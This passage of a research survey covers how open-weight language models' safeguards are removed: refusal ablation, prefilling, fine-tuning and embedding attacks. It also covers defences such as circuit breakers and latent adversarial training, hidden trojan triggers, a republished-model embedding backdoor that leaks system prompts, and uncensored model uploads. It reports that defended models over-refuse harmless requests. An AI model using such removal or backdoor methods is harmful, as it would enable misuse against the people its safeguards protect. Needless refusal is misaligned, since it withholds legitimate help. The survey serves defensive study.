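Prefilling had little effect on these 8-billion-weight models but a larger effect on some smaller ones. It raised the success rate on a small Qwen model with SEAM from 1% to 34%. On a 3-billion-weight Llama model with SEAM, prefilling alone succeeded on 20% of BeaverTails requests, ablation alone on 41%, and the two combined on 80%.

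In a separate comparison using another judge, ablation beat fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with or without these safeguards:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 77% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |

This does not show that ablation is generally stronger than fine-tuning. Only a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, and an attacker could use only harmful examples, as Hossain and colleagues did. The 83% for TAR is also about three times the 26% in the earlier test, which used requests from the same collection, so the judge or another difference in the set-up must have had a large effect.

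Ablation did little harm to the models' general abilities. On MMLU, an exam similar to MMLU-Pro, one chosen edit lowered the score of the model without added safeguards from 68% to 67%, and that of the SEAM model from 63% to 61.5%. TAR itself did far more damage, since the model with that safeguard scored only 47% before any attack.

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference abstract, appears to describe the same experiments under another title, so it should not count as independent confirmation. A separate study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), supports the general point. It tested three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard, and a small model with safety built into its pretraining. Harmful answers increased substantially when attackers combined malicious instructions with prefilling, and also when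 they ablated refusal in the model's internal representations.

Of the attacks in these two studies, only the ablation in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* is continuous. That paper's other attack and Kuo and colleagues' prefilling both use text, while Kuo and colleagues' ablation edits the weights. Neither study tested optimised embeddings. Together, they show that a safeguard against fine-tuning can leave a model open to attacks that need fewer resources, including a continuous attack.

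Ablation takes little effort because the attacker needs only the refusal direction described in the 2024 study, not examples of harmful answers. If a model is trained so that its refusals are harder to remove by fine-tuning, those refusals may still depend on that direction just as much.

### Cost, skill and permanence

The table compares ways to remove safeguards for someone who can already run the model. The amounts of data are what the experiments used, and less might be enough.

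| Route | Data | Computation | Does the change last? | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 64 to 1,350 examples in most tests | Paid once; needs gradients | Yes, in a file anyone can run | Slight if the attacker selects for it, otherwise sometimes severe |
| Refusal ablation | A few hundred prompts, no harmful answers | Paid once; no gradients | Yes as a weight edit, no if applied to activations | About one point on MMLU for a model without added safeguards |
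| Pruning | Some sample text | Paid once; no gradients | Yes | Depends on how much the attacker deletes |
| Prefilling | One opening sentence | Almost none | No | None to the model itself |
| Optimised embeddings | An opening to aim for; sample requests if one change must work for many | A search for each request or for each universal perturbation; needs gradients | No, the attacker supplies the vectors every time | Some replies become repetitive |
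| Random noise | A few requests for tuning | Repeated attempts for each request; no gradients | No | Some replies repeat themselves |

Embedding attacks compare best with fine-tuning and ablation when the attacker has only a few requests. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, a search took little more than a second on average, and the attacker didn't need to collect training data. Fine-tuning and ablation need preparation only once, so an attack that repeats its search for every request eventually takes more resources in total. This probably explains why an attack that takes seconds cost Hossain and colleagues several times as much as fine-tuning.

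A universal perturbation avoids repeating the search for each prompt. For Llama-2-7B, 20 altered vectors take up about 160 kilobytes and the model about 13 gigabytes, so the perturbation would be much easier to share than a modified copy of the model. The recipient would need the matching model and software that accepts vectors in place of text. The advantage over sharing a LoRA file is slight, because that file is also small compared with the model and common software already supports it.

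Prefilling takes the least skill, because the attacker only has to write the start of the model's reply. Fine-tuning takes more, but it uses the same tools that people use to adapt models for ordinary purposes. A continuous attack usually needs code that changes the model's embeddings or activations while it runs. The difference matters most for people who could not carry out any of these attacks themselves. They can download a model that someone else has published with its refusals removed and use it like any other, which is more convenient than anything a continuous attack offers them.

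Keeping the weights unchanged could help an attacker in some settings. Suppose a company lets an employee run an approved model and checks that nobody has altered the model file. The check would detect fine-tuning or a weight edit, but it would miss a change to the activations. It would also miss prefilling, which is simpler, so the employee could try that first.

### Adding abilities

Fine-tuning can also teach a model things it did not know. OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology tasks related to creating threats, using web access, and at hacking challenges, using a coding environment. In both areas the resulting models did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of risk. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss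 might add slightly to what other open-weight models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier.

The conclusion applies to the models of August 2025, and OpenAI was judging its own product. But fine-tuning can train a model to get better at planning an experiment or breaking into a computer, while an embedding attack can only release knowledge already in the model's weights. A developer who wants to know how dangerous a released model could become therefore has to include strong fine-tuning in its tests.

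A test based only on fine-tuning could also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that resists fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to ablation, as SEAM was. For this reason, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

### If the other routes were closed

This suggests that continuous attacks would matter most on a model that resisted simpler methods. That is plausible, because a safeguard that only makes refusals harder to train away leaves the knowledge in place, and any attack that reaches it without training could succeed. The results for SEAM fit this account, but ablation worked better than optimised embeddings. An attacker who found fine-tuning blocked would probably try ablation and prefilling next, and search over embeddings only if both failed.

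Confirming that embedding attacks matter in this way would require a useful model that withstood fine-tuning, ablation and prefilling but failed against an embedding attack. None of these studies reports such a model. Che et al. and Hossain et al. tested embedding attacks but not ablation, while Kuo et al. and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested ablation but not optimised embeddings.

The nearest case is the TAR model in Che and colleagues' study, and it counts slightly against the idea. Fine-tuning largely failed on this model, and the embedding and latent-space attacks failed too. None of the tampering attacks raised its WMDP-Bio score above 0.36, from 0.28 before the attacks. But the model often struggled to write fluently and scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original. It may have resisted the attacks because it was so badly damaged, so the result does not show what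 would happen to a model that still worked well and had equally strong protection.

If a developer successfully filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data, continuous attacks, ablation and prefilling have nothing to recover. Fine-tuning then becomes the main threat because it can teach the model that knowledge.

Continuous attacks have little advantage over other methods when hardware is limited. Someone who can run a very large model but lacks the hardware to train it could add random noise, but they could also use prefilling or ablation, which need no gradients. Continuous attacks have a clearer advantage when a server accepts embeddings but its operator keeps the weights, because customers can change the input vectors but cannot fine-tune the model, prune it or ablate its refusals.

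## Defences trained or tested with these attacks

Developers can run continuous attacks during training, so that the model learns to refuse even when its embeddings or activations are altered, and again afterward to test the result. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards rarely needs these attacks, because fine-tuning or refusal ablation usually works at least as well.

### How adversarial training works

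In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model repeatedly during training and corrects its response each time. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, did this with changes to the embeddings. Each of their training examples has a harmful request, a safe answer ("Sorry, I can't do that") and a harmful answer. The training program then repeats three steps:

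1. It holds the weights fixed and searches for a small change to the request's embeddings that makes the harmful answer more probable.
2. It keeps that change in place and adjusts the weights to make the safe answer more probable and the harmful answer less probable.
3. It trains the model on ordinary conversations, with no attack, to preserve its usefulness.

In symbols, the program looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average of

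$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

Here $x$ is the harmful request, $\delta$ is the change found in the first step, $y$ is the safe answer and $\hat y$ is the harmful one. The last term uses an ordinary request $x_u$ and its answer $y_u$. Without it, a model could do well on the training objective by refusing every request. Each new search targets the updated model, so the attacks adapt as the model changes.

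R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues, runs a similar loop with text attacks. It needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the model to find one adversarial text. The method of Xhonneux and colleagues needs 10 of each to find one change to the embeddings, or about 128 times fewer passes, because the gradient shows how to adjust every number at once, while a text search has to try many tokens. Over a whole training run, their method used at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2. On one graphics processor, a single weight update took 3.2 seconds with their method and 26 minutes with R2D2, though each R2D2 update covered four times as many examples. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also identifies the computation needed to find strong adversarial prompts as the factor that limits training on text.

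This training covers only small changes around the original embeddings, so only experiments can show whether the resistance it builds carries over to text attacks.

### Training against changed embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion weights and attacked them with text. One attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request. It succeeded on 10% of 40 requests to their version of Zephyr-7B, compared with 40% for a related model trained with R2D2.

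CAPO, a variant of the method, penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, so it doesn't need ordinary conversations for training. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted all the attacks on all 40 requests, though this result is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. The version that uses ordinary conversations did less well, and PAIR still had a high success rate against the Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B models trained with it.

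The improvement depended on the attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave another model, Gemma, the same training without changing its embeddings, it became no more robust.

They also compared several versions of Gemma and reported a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to continuous attacks and resistance to GCG, the text attack from 2023. The reported p-value of 0.0075 matches this correlation with only four data points, so the result is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation among nine models they tested for refusal.

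Adversarial training can make a model seem safe by making it refuse too much. Benchmarks such as MMLU can miss this because testers usually send the questions without a chat template. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore used a chat template to send 40 harmless requests, worded as commands like the harmful requests in HarmBench. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered a harmful request when it was worded politely. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own models, although these refused far fewer of the harmless requests.

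Researchers were already training earlier language models such as BERT on altered embeddings by 2020, before the attacks on chat models, often to improve the models' accuracy. But Xhonneux and colleagues took the search method for their defence directly from the attack that Schwinn and colleagues published in October 2023. Three of that paper's four authors also worked on the defence, which appeared seven months later.

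### Training against changed activations

Latent adversarial training uses the same loop but changes the activations at inner layers. The aim is to uncover weaknesses without having to find the inputs that trigger them (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, 2025).

In 2024, Casper and colleagues tested the method on problems that were absent from the training: unfamiliar kinds of attack, and trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model give a planted response. They measured how well each model combined ordinary accuracy with robustness to unfamiliar attacks. On an image classifier, latent training improved this measure by 68% more than training on altered images did. On a text classifier, it improved the measure by only 1.1% more than training on altered embeddings did.

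Casper and colleagues planted the same eight trojans in Llama-2-7B-chat, the only chat model in their study, in two experiments with different training text. Latent training removed the trojans better in one experiment, and embedding training in the other. In some set-ups, both methods left a trojan more firmly in place than before. The study did not test jailbreaks.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a more specific goal. Casper and colleagues had looked for changes that pushed the model away from a good answer, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues looked for changes that pushed it toward a harmful one. To strengthen refusals, they changed both the embeddings and the activations at several layers. The table shows how often text attacks then succeeded on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

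| Attack | Original model | More refusal training | Refusal training with continuous attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the improvement, except against PAIR, where it made the model more vulnerable. The table does not show how much the latent changes added, because the last column combines them with changes to the embeddings. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding training alone, and it protected the model less on average than the combination did.

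The true success rates may be lower, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automatic grader counted were false alarms. They also got past the Llama 3 model's refusals manually, by presenting a harmful request as a school history question. The training lowered the model's MMLU score from 64% to 61%.

On Llama 2, the combined training used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and about 36 times fewer processor-hours. Processor-hours are a better measure of the compute required, because the count of passes ignores how many a processor can run at once.

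Latent training had its clearest success against trojans. Other researchers had trained five models to give harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues used latent training to remove this behaviour without knowing the keywords, and it worked on all five models. They scored the answers with a program that gives safer answers higher scores. One model's answers to prompts containing its keyword averaged −10.1 at first, −4.3 after ordinary training and 2.5 after latent training. This protection is useful for hosted models too, since any customer who knows a keyword can type it.

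The unlearning results matter more for released models, because Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the models after unlearning. Zephyr-7B scored 62.5% on WMDP-Bio, the test of hazardous biology. One unlearning method lowered this to 37.4%, and adding latent training lowered it to 26.9%, close to guessing. The researchers then retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples from the material it was supposed to forget. The scores rose to 63.0% without latent training and 55.4% with it. On average across the methods and subjects tested, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost score without latent training and 59.9% with it.

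Latent training therefore slowed the recovery of knowledge without preventing it. The study's discussion reached a similar conclusion in 2024, describing latent training as useful but with "much room for improvement" in resistance to fine-tuning. Stephen Casper, a senior author of this study who had also led the earlier one, worked with Che a year later on the experiments in which brief fine-tuning undid every unlearning method that kept the model useful.

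The 2025 paper's title claims that latent training improves how a model represents refusal. This does not necessarily make the model more resistant to refusal ablation, because a clearer refusal direction could also be easier to find and remove.

### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breaking. This method trains a model to change the activations that lead to a harmful answer, instead of teaching it to give a better one.

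The training uses two collections of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and refusals. On the harmful text, the program turns the model's activations away from those of the original model. On the other text, it keeps the two models' activations close together:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_1 \max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big) + c_2\, \lVert g - g' \rVert$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the original and new activations on harmful text, and $g$ and $g'$ are those on ordinary text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between the two aims.

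When the new model starts a harmful answer, its activations no longer lead to a sensible continuation, so it breaks off or writes nonsense. The training needs no attacks, because the activations behind a harmful answer should be similar whichever prompt produced it. If a model already refuses harmful requests, Zou and colleagues train it on the harmful answers without the requests, because the requests would trigger a refusal instead of the activations they want to change.

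They tested the method on two open-weight models and compared it with R2D2:

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
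| Changed activations | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |

R2D2, which trains against GCG, did best against that attack but gave much weaker protection against the others. Circuit breakers protected both models against all the attacks and barely changed their scores for written answers on MT-Bench.

#### The dispute over embedding attacks

The low success rates for optimised embeddings are doubtful. An attacker who can change the vectors without limit should be able to force almost any answer, so a rate of 10% or 16% may mean that the search was too weak. The attack's failure on about a fifth of the requests to the original Llama-3-8B, which had no added defence, also suggests this. Schwinn and colleagues later used a longer search and broke both circuit-breaking models on every request, although their more generous rule for counting successes may explain part of the difference.

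Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs" in the caption to their results. The conference version of *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* keeps that caption and the original success rates. The caption predates the stronger tests, so it was not written in response to them.

The caption's description of the attack as unrealistic is fair for a hosted model that accepts only text. It does not fit the models in the study, because anyone can download the original Mistral and Llama models. Gray Swan AI, the company where Zou worked, also released the circuit-breaking versions, according to *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a short independent review. Anyone who downloads them can carry out the attack.

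Circuit breakers' results against text attacks still hold, even though the defence fails against embedding attacks. Circuit breakers also helped against altered pictures, a continuous input that customers of many hosted models can send. In a test of 133 harmful requests on an open model that accepts pictures, they cut the attack's success rate by 84%, though the attacker could make only limited changes to the pictures.

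#### Refusals of harmless requests

The protection may reduce models' usefulness more than their MT-Bench scores suggest. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* found that it raised refusals of harmless prompts on the OR-Bench test from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues measured a smaller rise in the Llama model's refusals, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

One explanation for the gap, given in the discussion under *breaking circuit breakers*, is that many OR-Bench prompts are harmless but contain suspicious words, so models that react to those words instead of the whole request refuse them. For example, the circuit-breaking model refused to help someone with Covid get treatment "without breaking the law". Another participant pointed out that the model also refused harmful requests with no obvious warning words, so it must have learned more than a list of words.

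A developer can lower attack success rates simply by making a model refuse more often, so a defence should also be judged by how often it refuses harmless requests.

#### Monitoring activations

Zou and colleagues also tried monitoring the activations of an unchanged model. A small classifier read the activations during each answer and stopped the answer if they looked harmful. On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the success rate of the embedding attack from 80.4% to 12.2%, close to the result for circuit breakers. However, the attacker did not know about the classifier or try to fool it.

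The provider of a hosted model can run such a monitor and keep its details secret, but anyone running a downloaded model can leave the monitor out.

### Knowledge the model never learned

Adversarial training and circuit breakers are meant to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge in its weights, while filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep that knowledge out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) concludes in its subtitle that filtering "Builds Tamper-Resistant Safeguards into Open-Weight LLMs".

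Continuous attacks have nothing to recover from a model whose training data was well filtered, so fine-tuning is the harder test of this defence. Fine-tuning on harmless biology passages undid unlearning in Che and colleagues' experiments, but it should do far less to a filtered model, which has little hidden knowledge to bring back. The attacker would have to find the dangerous material and train the model on enough of it.

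How well this works depends on the filter, and published results are mixed. A filter can miss documents, and a capable model may be able to work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science.

Filtering also doesn't prevent some kinds of misuse. Harassment and propaganda require little more than the ability to write, which a developer cannot filter out of a language model. A user who has a dangerous document can paste it into the request and ask the model to explain it. The developer still has to rely on refusals in these cases.

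Another drawback of filtering is that it has to happen before pretraining. Applying a better filter later means repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage of development, whereas a developer can add circuit breakers to a finished model.

### Which models benefit, and when

In the experiments on refusal, training with continuous attacks mainly produced models that resist text attacks. This resistance is most useful to the provider of a hosted model, whose customers can attack only through text or media. The provider can also install the improved model for every customer at once, and retrain it when someone finds a new attack.

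A company that serves an open-weight model to customers can benefit in much the same way by switching to a hardened version. Someone who downloads a model for their own product can too, but must first learn that the new version exists and choose to install it.

These defences do not constrain an attacker who uses the undefended version of a model. Adding circuit breakers to Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not change the copies people already had, and the defended version has no new abilities that would justify the extra work of attacking it. Publishing an attack can therefore lead to a better defence without making any existing copy safer.

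For open-weight models, these defences can only help with future releases. A safeguard in a new model makes little difference if an older, undefended model is just as useful for the attacker's purpose. It matters more when the new model is considerably more capable, because the attacker then has a reason to try to break it.

A developer has only one chance to get the defence right before releasing a model's weights. Circuit breakers withstood the embedding attack in the study that introduced them but failed against a longer search. A developer who had released a model based on the first result would have had no way to recall it.

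There is also little evidence about how these defences work on the most capable models. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models with at most 7 billion weights, and neither Sheshadri and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues reported tests on language models with more than about 8 billion. Continuous attacks take little compute, which makes it easier to try this training on larger models, but these experiments do not show how much it would protect them.

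## Modified open-weight models in circulation

People who remove an open-weight model's refusals often upload the result to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

Three studies have tried to count these uploads. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the site for words such as "uncensored". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced the models and training data behind each upload, so they could also find models whose descriptions did not mention missing safeguards. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched for a longer list of words, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and had GPT-5 sort the results.

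| Study | Uploads | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had any |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 by September 2025 | Modified models, copies of them and probably some ordinary role-play models |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 modified models and 8,164 compressed copies, January 2024 to early March 2026 | Only models whose safeguards someone removed on purpose |

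The studies' definitions differ too much for their totals to show growth. The figures from 10a Labs are the clearest because they separate modified models from compressed copies, which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a home computer. Each modified model had 2.4 such copies on average, and three accounts made about half of them. One of those accounts is no longer on Hugging Face, but according to 10a Labs, other people's copies of its models are still available. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so the number of mistakes is unknown.

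Most models advertised as uncensored comply with harmful requests. Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied at least partly with 80% of them on average, compared with 19% for five unmodified models. But many modified models are small, which limits how much factual information they can store. In the 10a Labs data, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on ordinary laptops and graphics cards.

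Sokhansanj also recorded 43.1 million downloads, although Hugging Face gave no figure for about a tenth of the uploads. For comparison, the official Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million. Lin and colleagues report more than 19 million downloads for one model in their count, but that model is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original release that had no safeguards to remove.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. One person may download the same file for every new computer or rented server, and a company that hosts a model can serve many people from one download. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models. A company has since begun selling access to open-weight models without their safeguards, including a version of the recent GLM-5.3, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service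 for uncensored AI models*. Hugging Face's download figures do not include the company's customers.

### How uploaders remove refusals

Before researchers published refusal ablation in June 2024, uploaders removed refusals by fine-tuning models on harmful examples, or on conversations from which they had deleted every refusal. Uploaders then adopted ablation under the name "abliteration". By May 2026, abliterated models outnumbered those modified by other methods on Hugging Face, according to research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research group supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR article published by WYSU, reported the research.

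Many recent modified models were made with Heretic, a free tool released in late 2025 that ablates a model's refusals with a single command. In November 2025, it accounted for 132 of the modified models that 10a Labs counted, or 55.5% of the month's total, and its share was 54% in early 2026. These figures are based on the models' descriptions, and 21% of all the modified models have no indication of the method used.

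Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which republished the story in May. The 10a Labs figures imply only about 800 models by early March. Two months of growth at the rate 10a Labs measured would not explain the gap. Weidmann may be counting compressed copies, or models that 10a Labs' search missed.

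The edits that people openly share are permanent ones, and none of these sources records anyone using a continuous attack outside research. Such use would probably not show up in them, because someone who alters embeddings privately has no modified model to upload. A universal perturbation could circulate as a small file of vectors, but the studies covered models, training data and applications. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence against private use.

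These edits still draw on activation research, because Heretic searches a model's activations for the refusal direction before it changes the weights. People who download the finished model don't need to work with its activations.

### How quickly copies appear

Weidmann said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Financial Times journalists used Heretic on Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware. One uploader in the 10a Labs data used the tool on models from 72 families in 79 days. These examples show how quickly someone can modify models, but none of the studies measured the usual delay between a model's release and its first modified copy.

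The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face rose from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026, according to WYSU. The number of modified models of all kinds was already growing. In Sokhansanj's data, it grew fastest in the second half of 2024, just after refusal ablation was published. Sokhansanj links the jumps to releases of new open-weight models, although the timing is also consistent with publication having helped uploaders. Growth slowed in 2025, when fewer notable models came out, even though the method was still freely available.

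Uploaders also seem to modify whichever models are popular. The share of new uploads based on Chinese models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes this rise to Qwen's availability rather than a preference for Chinese models.

The release of the tool Heretic, about 17 months after the paper on refusal ablation, was followed by a clearer jump in uploads. Uploaders published about 89 modified models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month afterward. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. With Heretic, uploaders who wanted to ablate refusals no longer had to write or adapt code that worked on the model's inner layers.

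Heretic may not account for the whole increase. Excluding the models attributed to it, uploaders still published about 155 a month, well above the earlier average. Some of these uploaders may have used Heretic without mentioning it. The search may also have found a larger share of new models than of old ones, if Heretic's users label their work more consistently.

These two increases aren't proof that publishing the original method caused them, because new models, easier software and growing demand arrived in the same period. Nobody can observe how many models people would have modified without the 2024 paper.

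### Reported misuse

Some people build applications on modified models and publish the code on GitHub. 10a Labs found 1,643 of these applications and classified 411 as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that the missing safeguards would have blocked. Nine were dedicated malware generators. The largest group, 37%, was general chatbots. Published code indicates what its author intended, but it doesn't show that anyone used the application to commit a crime. Most of these projects also seem to have few followers, averaging about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

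Developers published about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before Heretic, and the supply of modified models does not fully explain it. 10a Labs connects the rise to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. The Dolphin family of uncensored models, which is easy to get through Ollama, powers 30% of the applications. This suggests that convenience matters more to developers than the number of models available.

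Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings about uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Experienced users gave newcomers instructions and scripts for building cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. They also identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. Some erotic role-play services produced sexual content involving children.

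*Malla* (2024), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, shows that criminals used hosted models as well as open-weight ones. Two of the malicious services it examined used Pygmalion-13B, an open model popular for role-play, and another used an uncensored version of Llama 2. DarkGPT, however, ran on Davinci-003, a hosted OpenAI model that refused very few requests. Davinci-003 and an older model from the same family were better than the two open models at writing malicious code and phishing emails. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, so this comparison may no longer hold.

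Individual reports sometimes indicate whether removing safeguards played a part. WYSU describes a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted to get around a model's refusals to make scam calls. Another user recommended Heretic, but the report does not say whether the first user took the advice or made any calls. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. The report does not identify the model or establish that its answer was correct, so it is hard to tell what the missing safeguards contributed. People have also used popular hosted chatbots to plan mass violence despite their safeguards.

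These cases are known because the people involved published code, advertised a service or wrote about what they were doing. A comparison of reported cases would probably understate the role of open-weight models, because providers of hosted models can search their logs, while someone who uses a downloaded model privately leaves no public trace.

A download is not evidence of misuse either. Security researchers use models without safeguards to imitate attackers, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. Counts of models and downloads do not distinguish these uses from criminal ones.

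### Altered tokens in republished models

A person who republishes a model can also attack the people who download it. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with a single embedding. The attacker first searches for a vector that makes the model behave in a chosen way, as in an ordinary embedding-space attack, then stores it in the embedding table as the row for one token and uploads the altered model. The model uses the attacker's vector whenever that token appears in someone's text and behaves exactly as before on all other text.

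An attacker can change one token's row in the embedding table of an open-weight model and circulate the altered copy. If a company unknowingly builds a text-only service on that copy, an outsider can trigger the attack by typing a word. Text-only access usually protects a service because customers can send only the embeddings already in the table, but here the attacker has chosen one of them. The attacker can also choose a common token, so that honest users trigger the attack by accident.

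Yang and colleagues tested the attack on four open-weight models with 7 or 13 billion weights:

| What the altered token should do | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a fixed sentence, such as a false news claim | Vicuna-7B | 999 of 1,000 replies |
| Answer in the style of a pirate | Llama 2 | 99 of 100 replies |
| Stop refusals of harmful questions | Vicuna-7B | 4 refusals in 100 questions |
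| Reveal the operator's hidden instructions word for word | Mistral-7B | 98 of 100 tests |

The first attack needed only ten examples to compute the vector. The pirate test is harmless, but it shows that one embedding can change the style of every reply without determining its content. An attacker could use the same technique to insert false statements into otherwise normal answers. The test on harmful questions counted refusals, so it does not show how useful the other 96 answers were.

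The attack by Yang and colleagues changes the model's embedding table, so comparing the model file with the original would expose it. They describe the weights as unchanged because they do not count the embedding table among them. Compressed copies are harder to check, because compression changes nearly every number in the file. A user could compress the official model with the same settings and compare the results, but people download ready-made copies to avoid that work. In March 2024, one person's compressed copy of Llama 2 had about 248,000 downloads, compared with 1.4 million for Meta's own version.

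The evidence for this attack comes from experiments. Studies of uploaded models have not reported any altered embeddings in circulation, but these studies sorted models mainly by name and description and did not compare the models' embedding tables with those of the originals.

Attackers have used simpler methods to reach people who download models. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* reported on a fake copy of an OpenAI release that showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The fake included a script that installed information-stealing malware on Windows computers. An altered embedding cannot take over a computer this way, but a malware scanner would be less likely to detect it because it is one row of numbers among thousands.

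## Does publishing these attacks add risk?

Any estimate of the risk added by publishing an attack depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend estimating marginal risk, the risk that open models add to a stated baseline such as existing technology or hosted models. Without a baseline, they argue, researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pandemic-causing pathogens, but such information is also available on the Internet.

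Their method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues designed these steps for model releases. They also apply to publishing an attack, but the baseline is different because the weights are already public, fine-tuning already removes refusals, and anyone can download a modified copy. A new attack adds risk only if it lets people do something they couldn't do before, or if it lets more people do what was already possible.

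### The case that publication only documents the risk

Anyone who downloads a model's weights already has full control of them, and a later paper does not extend that control. Researchers had already removed refusals by fine-tuning in three 2023 studies when *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* appeared in June 2024. On this view, researchers who keep quiet protect nobody and leave the public believing that the safeguards of open-weight models work. The developer's decision whether to release the weights is the one that matters, and developers and governments can only decide well about release if they know how easily people can remove the safeguards.

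The argument is right about what attackers could do in principle, but many of them would never manage it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of skill, who can use a finding but could not have made it themselves. How much risk publication adds depends on the size of this group, which we cannot infer from the weights being public.

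It is also possible for the release and the publication both to be necessary for the same harm. Let $N(r,p)$ be the number of people who succeed in misusing a model, where $r$ is 1 if the developer releases the weights and $p$ is 1 if researchers publish the attack. Publication then adds

$$N(1,1) - N(1,0)$$

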